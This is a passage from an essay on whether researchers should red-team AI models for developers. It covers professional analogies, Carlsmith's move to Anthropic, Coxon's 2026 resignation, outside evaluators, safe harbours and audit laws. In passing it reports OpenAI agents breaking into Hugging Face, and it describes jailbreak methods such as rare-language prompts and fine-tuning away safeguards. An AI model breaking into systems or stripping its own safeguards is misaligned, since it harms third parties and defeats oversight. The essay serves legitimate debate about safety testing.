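The comparison with auditors is also weaker when red teamers help fix the problems they find. An auditor who rewrites a company's books is doing its bookkeeping, and a red teamer who designs new safeguards after finding flaws in the old ones is likewise working on the product. This may be the most useful thing she does, but she can't then defend herself by saying that she only inspects.

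The reply is weakest if the company's whole project is wrong. An accountant who keeps honest books for a drug cartel isn't fighting crime, however carefully he looks for missing money. If the only thing wrong with a model is that it might explain how to make a nerve agent, a tester who gets that fixed has opposed what the company was doing wrong. But if the company is wrong to race to build AI that nobody can control, she has only fixed a side problem while the race continues. So before she compares herself to an auditor, she has to decide what she thinks the company is doing wrong.

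### Doctors at executions

Other professions have had to judge the argument that taking part in something makes it safer. The American Medical Association tells doctors not to take part in executions, even though a skilled doctor might spare the prisoner a good deal of pain. Doctors may hold any opinion about the death penalty, but the association holds that members of a profession devoted to preserving life when there is hope of doing so shouldn't help the state end a life.

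Under the association's rules, a doctor may not choose the injection site, start the drip, monitor the prisoner's vital signs or give technical advice. Nor may she inspect or test the equipment, which is about the closest parallel to red teaming in an execution. But she may relieve a prisoner's acute suffering while he waits, for instance by giving him a tranquilliser if he asks, and she may certify his death once someone else has declared it. The forbidden tasks help the execution go smoothly, while the permitted ones treat a patient or record a fact.

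One objection is that prisoners suffer when doctors refuse on principle to take part. If the state is going to kill a man anyway, he would surely prefer that someone competent insert the needle. Some doctors accept this argument and take part, which they can do because the association's code isn't law. But their presence doesn't always help. When Oklahoma executed Clayton Lockett in 2014, a doctor helped place the intravenous line, but it failed, and Lockett took about 43 minutes to die.

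The rule probably shouldn't be applied to AI unchanged. The purpose of an execution is death, so a doctor who makes it go more smoothly is helping with what she objects to. An AI company doesn't want a disaster, and the people a red teamer protects are mostly members of the public who would like the model to be safe. The red teamer is in some ways closer to the doctor with the tranquilliser. But the distinction between helping the people at risk and helping the procedure along still applies, and it counts against testers whose work mainly helps get a release approved.

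### Psychologists at interrogations

In 2005, by contrast, a task force of the American Psychological Association decided that psychologists could ethically advise on national security interrogations, including those at Guantánamo Bay, to help keep them "safe, legal, ethical and effective". Six of the nine voting members had ties to the military or intelligence agencies.

The argument for taking part had some merit. Michael Gelles, a psychologist with the US Navy's criminal investigators, saw records of a prisoner's interrogation at Guantánamo in 2002 and objected. His warnings reached the Navy's top lawyer, who fought to stop the abuse. Gelles couldn't have given those warnings if he had refused all involvement with interrogations.

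But the presence of such experts also helped to justify the interrogations. Justice Department lawyers cited medical and psychological staff as a safeguard when they argued that the CIA's harshest methods were legal. In 2006, after the American Psychiatric Association told its members not to take part directly in interrogations, the Pentagon said it would try to rely on psychologists instead.

Many psychologists objected, and in 2008 the association's members voted by about 59% to 41% to keep psychologists out of places where prisoners were held in violation of international law, unless they worked for the prisoners or for an independent human rights body. The leadership did little to enforce this. In 2015 the lawyer David Hoffman concluded, after an outside review, that association officials had coordinated with the Defense Department to keep the ethical guidelines loose, largely to win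 the department's favour. Several of the people he criticised disputed his findings and sued. A month after his report came out, the association's council voted 157 to 1 to bar psychologists from national security interrogations.

Some psychologists did make interrogations safer, as they claimed, but their profession set its standards with the agency that wanted their help, and those standards made the interrogations much easier for the agency to defend. AI companies aren't torturing anyone, and outside testers have no professional body that could bar them from the work, but standards for testing could be set in the same way. OpenAI has said that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet. If developers help to write them, testers should ask whether the standards would ever require anyone to refuse, and whether a tester who sees something wrong could report it to somebody the developer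 doesn't control.

### Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) makes one of the frankest attempts to answer these objections, explaining why he left a foundation where he had studied the risks of AI for nearly seven years. In November 2025 he was about to go further than testing by helping Anthropic design the character of its Claude models and the document that sets out how they should behave.

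Carlsmith was joining Anthropic even though he puts the probability that the technology it is developing destroys humanity's entire future at 10% or more. He thinks Anthropic has a serious chance of playing an important part in this, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. He also thinks a wiser world wouldn't allow any company to develop superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) given what is known today. The only viable kind of justification he sees for trying is that someone else might do it otherwise.

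He joined because he thought it might be the best way for him to help. He also believes Anthropic does more good than harm in expectation, since it can do things outsiders can't, such as studying frightening behaviour in the most capable models and sharing the results. He is less sure of this than he would like, and he distrusts any argument that relies on Anthropic making crippling commercial sacrifices. But he says his decision doesn't depend on believing that Anthropic does more good than harm. Someone who joins a harmful organisation should expect, as a first approximation, to strengthen whatever it does, but her own work may do enough good to outweigh the harm.

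Carlsmith recognises that this doesn't settle whether joining is permissible, because an act with good results can still be wrong. He responds mostly with an intuition that the people he knows who work on safety at AI companies, including some companies he considers worse than Anthropic, are doing the right thing.

That is a weak argument, especially as people tend to judge their friends generously. But Williams also relied heavily on an intuition about a case, and the two intuitions are compatible, because George would have been making weapons, while Carlsmith has in mind people who look for ways AI might go wrong. On Lepora and Goodin's account, if Anthropic is wrong to build what it builds, Carlsmith is complicit to some degree, because he contributes voluntarily and has written that he understands the danger. He could accept all this and still say that the good he expects to do outweighs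 his complicity.

A red teamer who shares Carlsmith's views can give the same reasons he does, and she has less to justify because she doesn't build the product, can usually leave more easily, and normally owns no shares in the company. Carlsmith accepted equity, and one reader objected that a person who may have to call a model unsafe shouldn't stand to lose a fortune by doing so. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real but decided to accept it for now, citing the money he could donate, his own security and his family.

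His publishing terms are better than those many testers get. Anthropic has to approve what he publishes about his work there, but he may write freely about everything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He says that if he can't do roughly the public writing he wants to, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave.

### What a disclaimer can remove

Carlsmith wrote partly because he worried that people would take his move to Anthropic as a sign that the company deserves more trust than it does. That worry is about endorsement, which is different from complicity. An unnamed contractor can contribute a great deal to a release without endorsing it. A professor's praise for the company in a newspaper is an endorsement even if she never worked on the model, though it may also help the company.

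A public disclaimer can reduce a tester's endorsement, but it doesn't change what she has already contributed. If her fixes helped a company release a model recklessly, they helped just as much whether or not she said she disapproved. On Lepora and Goodin's account, the disclaimer lowers her blame because it shows that she didn't share the company's purpose. But it also proves that she knew what she was contributing to, so she can't later claim ignorance.

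Disclaimers don't fully solve even the problem of endorsement. Carlsmith's own readers got mixed messages. One told him that the bold parts of his essay gave a very different picture from the rest. Another pointed out that many Anthropic employees seemed to share his fears, but that these fears didn't appear to guide the company's lobbying. Most people who learn that a respected researcher has joined or tested for a company will never read her essay about it. METR had to correct people who thought it had audited GPT-4, even though the system card had stated some of the limits of METR's tests.

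Some of the endorsement may also be accurate, and a disclaimer shouldn't remove that part. Carlsmith admits that he feels more comfortable at Anthropic than he would at some of its competitors, and readers can fairly infer that from his choice to work there. A company can also benefit from being criticized, because a fierce critic who agrees to work with it makes it look open to criticism.

Before she starts, a tester could ask for a contract that lets the company use her name or mention her work only alongside a short statement, in her own words, of what she tested, what she couldn't see and whether she thinks the model should be released. If the company refuses to print her view on release, it is probably more interested in using her name than in hearing her opinion.

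## Is it better to refuse, leave or test from outside?

A researcher who can't get acceptable terms from a developer has other ways to make AI safer. She can turn the developer down and say why. If she already works for one, she can quit. She can also test public models without asking permission, or test them for a government. The case for red teaming for a developer depends partly on how much these alternatives achieve.

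### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to an organisation that is getting worse. People can leave, which he called "exit", or try to change it by complaining, which he called "voice". Managers listen more carefully to someone who might leave, so the threat of exit gives voice much of its force. But people who leave can no longer complain from inside, and those who care most about quality often leave first. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railway. Its most demanding customers had switched to lorries, and public money covered its losses, so it could go on providing a bad service.

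The same thing could happen at an AI company. Suppose 30 of its 100 researchers would object to a reckless release. If ten of those 30 resign beforehand, only 20 of the remaining 90 would object, so the share of objectors falls from 30% to 22%.

Leaving an AI company also protects a researcher less than switching car brands protects a driver, because the researcher still has to live with whatever the company builds. Hirschman thought people have a reason to stay and try to prevent the worst when an organisation can harm them even after they leave. But he also saw that staying could go wrong, as it did for some officials who opposed the Vietnam War but stayed in Lyndon Johnson's administration. Their colleagues came to expect their objections and found them easy to discount.

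A red teamer's leverage in threatening to leave depends on what the developer wants from her. If it wants her skill at finding flaws, it may have trouble replacing her. If it mainly wants to say that she tested the model, she can hurt it most by refusing publicly. A refusal without a reason does very little, because the developer can't tell whether she objected to its terms or had a better offer. But if she declines before signing a confidentiality agreement, she is free to describe the terms she was offered, which she might not be if she accepted them.

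| Option | What she can see | Whom she can influence | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline an invitation | Public information and the terms on offer | The developer, if it needs her; the public, if she explains | The fee, and any flaw that only she would have found |
| Quit a developer and speak out | What she remembers, which soon goes out of date | Journalists, legislators and former colleagues | Salary, unvested shares and access |
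| Join an outside evaluator | What developers agree to show it | Developers and readers of its reports | Dependence on developers for access |
| Join a developer's board | What managers report, and what she can demand | The company's leaders | Duties of secrecy, and the use of her name |
| Test released models uninvited | The finished product | The developer, its users and other researchers | Possible loss of accounts, and legal risk |
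| Test for a public authority | What the law or an agreement lets it see | Officials, and through them the developer | Official secrecy and changes of government policy |

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that it and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Coxon had spent three years on pretraining rather than red teaming. Pretraining is the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text, so his work contributed directly to capabilities.

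According to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*, Coxon moved to Anthropic in May because he thought it was more open about safety than OpenAI, and he took his worries to his managers before he left. He also considered switching to a safety role there, but decided that "even working on safety at Anthropic felt like being complicit in the race".

*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that he considered the companies' safety work genuine but inadequate under such competitive pressure, and that he thought private companies shouldn't be deciding alone whether to build this technology. In his posts, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* printed in Turkish, he argued that people who hurry to make advanced AI safe because they expect someone to build it anyway should first be extremely confident that no better path is available. This argument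 also applies to red teamers. He believed there was a better path, because the attack on Hugging Face had made an agreement on pace between American companies more feasible. He therefore urged researchers still working at AI companies to "call for different conditions", in the English wording of Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*.

He left Anthropic after four months, two months before his first shares would have vested, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. He still owned shares in OpenAI. Giving up the Anthropic shares made it harder to dismiss his warning as marketing, but he had little new evidence to offer. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its rivals, and that he was worried about where the industry was going. A red teamer who had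 found a dangerous flaw would have had more to tell the public, though her contract might have stopped her from disclosing it.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. Although he and Coxon largely agreed about the danger, Hubinger chose to stay. His reply shows that an insider can sometimes say alarming things publicly without resigning, although OpenAI's dismissals a month later gave less senior employees a reason to be careful.

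### What the resignation changed

Coxon accepted that his leaving wouldn't by itself slow the race, as Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* reports. But politicians noticed his resignation. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, quotes a House Democrat who wanted Congress to "act with urgency". The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the resignation with getting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate to support the same bill. That is the newspaper's interpretation, and the summer's break-ins may have influenced the senators as much as Coxon did. Three senators' support is also far from enough to make the bill law.

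In October, Coxon testified before the New York City Council at the invitation of its speaker, Julie Menin. Menin was sponsoring a proposal to give whistleblowers part of any fines AI companies pay after reported violations, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. Another proposal would require third-party validation of some AI systems before anyone could deploy them in the city. Several companies sent representatives to answer questions in public after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them. The council was still considering the proposals.

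It's harder to show that Anthropic changed anything because of Coxon. Four days after his posts, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development and for outside auditors with an employee's access. The posts may have prompted this, but METR had been studying Anthropic's internal data since 12 August, nearly four weeks before Coxon resigned, so the company was already moving towards deeper access. There is no public evidence that either Anthropic or OpenAI slowed down because he left.

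Coxon's resignation did lead at least one colleague to speak out sooner. Joe Benton had quietly left Anthropic's safety team two weeks earlier and had planned to explain his reasons at some point, but he published them that same week.

Another red teamer who resigns may not have a similar effect. Journalists and politicians were paying unusual attention to AI when Coxon left, two months after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and he was leaving a company known for caution. The twentieth researcher to resign will probably get much less attention, even with better evidence.

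### Leaving to build or join an evaluator

Benton was about to join METR when he published *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026). He thinks competition makes every frontier company invest too little in safety, and that even holding AI progress at its present pace could be a win. But he doubts that governments will have the political will to restrain companies while outsiders can't see what they are doing. A company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. He went to METR to help show that independent checks are possible.

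Josh Engels left Google DeepMind's AGI safety team for METR at about the same time. He had turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Indian Express' *‘We need more time’* (2026). He too wanted AI development to slow down, and wanted researchers to know how well aligned current systems are. At METR he planned to study how misalignment arises in training and whether the present remedies are good enough.

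Neither man needed to stop working with AI companies, since METR can see unreleased models only with the developers' consent. They may be unusually good at using this access, because former employees are more likely to know which records exist and which questions managers would rather avoid. But a former employee may also be assessing old friends or still own shares in the company. Hubinger, for instance, used to be Benton's manager. METR has to decide which assessments former employees can do fairly.

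It's too early to say whether these two moves have changed how any company behaves, and nobody has published evidence that they have. There has been more time to see the results of Beth Barnes's departure from OpenAI. TIME reports that she left in the summer of 2022, after three years, because she thought a neutral outside body should be developing evaluations. She had also been one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees and thought she would be more effective outside because, she said, "I am not very good at navigating political things."

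She started alone, with a project at the Alignment Research Center that became METR. When METR tested GPT-4, it had no right to publish its findings, but by October 2026 it was working inside Anthropic on terms that gave the company no veto over METR's conclusions about risk. AI incidents and public pressure also pushed companies to open up, but among the departures described here, hers has had the clearest effect on what companies do.

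That doesn't mean most researchers should leave and start an evaluator. Barnes left early, when hardly anyone was doing this work, and METR took years to win the terms it now has. Someone who leaves today would more likely join an existing group. Barnes's case also shows that exit and voice can work together, since she left OpenAI and then kept criticising AI companies with an organisation behind her. A critic could still object that METR's success gave developers a respected outsider to point to, which one person's public resignation doesn't.

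### Paul Christiano joins OpenAI's board

The day after Coxon resigned, Paul Christiano announced that he was joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. He had worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and founded the centre where METR began. Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that Christiano would sit on the Safety and Security Committee and attend meetings of the commercial arm's board as a non-voting observer.

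Christiano's views were nearly as alarming as Coxon's. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% over the next three years. He said the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined the board because he thought OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it "rises to the occasion".

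His estimates suggest a reason to stay inside. If the risk stayed at 4% a year, it would come to about 11.5% over three years. He says 15%, so he apparently expects later years to be more dangerous. Someone who expects the worst decisions to come later may do more good by being at the company when it makes them. This is Hirschman's argument for staying, and it has the same weakness, because a person can always say that the important decision is still ahead.

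Christiano has more formal power than a red teamer. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee he now sits on could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. But he is one member, and a director has duties of confidentiality too. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra a few weeks after he joined, but there is no public evidence that he or the committee influenced the decision.

He tried to limit what others would read into his appointment by writing that it was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. He also wrote that people should judge every developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results". That is good advice, and it means his presence alone shouldn't reassure readers. But someone still has to verify the behavior and results, and at present that is often an outside tester.

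### Testing without an invitation

A researcher who wants to find flaws but doesn't want to work for a developer can attack the model once it is public. Nicholas Carlini's work shows how much an outsider can find. At a workshop in October 2024, Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, described getting a model to reveal personal information from its training data and stealing parts of a language model that a company was selling, according to Freedom to Tinker, a Princeton technology policy blog.

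*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reviews many weaknesses that other outsiders had found. Some had got past safeguards by writing in languages rare in the training data. Others had used the companies' own customisation services to train away a model's safeguards without being noticed. Outsiders had also found numerous jailbreaks. Developers could learn from all this work for free.

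Uninvited researchers can choose what to test and needn't accept a developer's conditions on publication. But they see only the product. If a chatbot refuses a request, they may not be able to tell whether the model declined, a separate filter caught it or the website blocked the answer. The developer can also change the model during a study. Uninvited researchers could not have warned anyone about the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because those agents were still inside OpenAI.

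Models that anyone can download solve some of these problems. A researcher can run one on her own computer, examine its inner workings and attack it without risking an account ban. But the most capable models generally can't be downloaded, and a flaw in a downloadable model is harder to fix after release because the developer can't take back the copies.

### Suspended accounts and legal threats

AI companies' terms of service often forbid the attacks that red teamers need to try. Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers whose accounts OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection or Midjourney had suspended during public-interest research. One of the paper's co-authors, the artist Reid Southen, had shown that Midjourney's image generator reproduced existing artwork. Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation, and he soon lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions.

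Losing an account can also disrupt a researcher's other projects if they depend on the same model. Researchers may therefore choose milder attacks, or share what they find only with a few close contacts. Nobody knows how common this is, because the paper's evidence came from informal discussions among people who had gone ahead with such work, which left out those too frightened to start.

Researchers also face legal risks. In the United States, a company could sue under a computer hacking law if it thought a researcher had exceeded her authorised access, or under a copyright law that bans getting round technical protections. It is unclear how far these laws cover attacks on AI models, but OpenAI accused the *New York Times* of hacking when the newspaper used research on OpenAI's models in a copyright lawsuit.

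Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour in which an AI company would promise not to sue people who test its systems in good faith. The company would also make reasonable efforts not to suspend their accounts, and reinstate any that it suspended by mistake. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, protect other people's data, avoid damaging systems and keep the details of a flaw confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

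A promise like this is worth little if the company can decide for itself who acted in good faith. Anthropic and Meta kept that decision for themselves in their existing policies, which mostly covered ordinary security flaws. Longpre and colleagues wanted the decision to be open to independent review. They also suggested that universities or nonprofits approve researchers' access, so that a company couldn't favour sympathetic researchers.

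One common objection is that criminals would pretend to be researchers. The proposal would base protection on what people did, not on who they say they are, so someone who used a jailbreak to commit fraud would get none. It couldn't protect anyone from criminal prosecution, though, because a company can only give up its own right to sue. In 2022 the US Department of Justice said prosecutors shouldn't charge people for good-faith security research, but that policy is easier to change than a law would be.

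### What developers have granted since 2024

Before the proposal came out, OpenAI read an early draft and extended its safe harbour to cover research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety, though the limits remained somewhat unclear. This is some of the best evidence that outsiders can change a developer's conduct without testing its models at its invitation.

Progress has been uneven since. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for research on the trustworthiness of AI, partly because it thought the main obstacles came from companies' terms rather than copyright law. Companies have also offered rewards for jailbreaks. In 2025, for example, OpenAI offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of ChatGPT Agent's biological safeguards, but testers had to apply and sign a confidentiality agreement, which made them more like invited red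 teamers than outside testers.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre et al., 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, four of them run by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Nine of the 12 allowed public disclosure, but only three let reporters stay anonymous. Of the four company systems, only Anthropic's allowed anonymity. Many researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had ways to report flaws. Google's programme covered three of the four types of prompt attack it had defined and sent reports of harmful content elsewhere.

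A channel for reporting flaws is useful, but the company may still close the reporter's account. An uninvited tester can reduce her risk by reading the rules first, using a separate account and reporting dangerous details privately. She would be safer still if she had a legal right to test.

### Government institutes and the law

A researcher can join a government institute such as AISI or CAISI and work for the public without testing uninvited. Developers then don't pay her salary, but they still control her early access to models, as AISI found when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. A government can also change an institute's priorities after an election, or keep a finding secret for its own reasons.

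The European Union has stronger powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which include the models behind chatbots. It can demand documents from a developer. If the documents don't show whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk at EU level, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer may have to provide access to the model, including its source code. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

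The Commission uses these powers to check compliance and investigate risks, and it needs a reason to demand an evaluation, so they don't provide a routine test before every release. They are also too new to judge by results. But the Commission could punish a developer for refusing access to a researcher it appointed, and no invited red teamer has a client with that power.

American states are moving towards regular audits. In 2025, Bommasani and colleagues noted that legislators in Illinois and New York were considering bills that would require frontier companies to publish safety protocols and undergo annual third-party audits. Illinois's audit requirement starts in 2028. California passed laws on AI auditing in 2026, a year after Bommasani and colleagues told the state that safe harbours for outside evaluators could make companies more transparent. Another California law, in force since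 January 2026, requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new frontier model's catastrophic risks, though a developer can comply by reporting that none did.

### What a legal duty changes

When testing is voluntary, a developer can present it as a sign of unusual care. Once the law requires every large developer to have its models tested, testing is no more a sign of unusual care than a financial audit is. The tester's reputation then does less to improve the company's, and the company can't threaten to stop the testing if it dislikes her report.

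A legal duty to audit also affects the argument about replaceability. If the law guarantees that someone will carry out the audit, the developer gets whatever credibility comes with it whether or not a particular researcher takes part. By lending credibility, she then adds almost no harm, and the choice depends on whether she would do the audit better than her replacement. A researcher who refuses voluntary red teaming because companies use it for publicity could therefore consistently agree to carry out a compulsory audit of the same model.

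But compulsory audits can still be dishonest. The law already required the audits that produced the false pollution readings in Gujarat. If an AI developer can choose its auditor and drop it the following year, an auditing law may mostly bring business to lenient firms. A researcher should therefore ask who would appoint her, and whether the developer could replace her for reaching a conclusion it disliked, before she relies on such a law to settle her doubts.

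The law won't settle those doubts if she thinks nobody should build such models at all. Executions are legal, but the American Medical Association still tells doctors not to take part. A compulsory audit may even reassure the public more than a voluntary one, since people could take a pass to mean that the state considers the model safe. On the other hand, officials can restrict a model based on her evidence, while a developer has no duty to follow a red teamer's advice to do so.

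A tester's own refusal could also become more powerful. Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* quotes OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer telling the council that even a 1% chance of catastrophe wouldn't be "remotely acceptable". If New York City required third-party validation before deployment, a tester who thought a model failed that standard could refuse to validate it. The developer would then have to fix the model, keep it out of the city or find someone else to approve it. Her refusal might not stop the deployment if the developer could easily find someone else.
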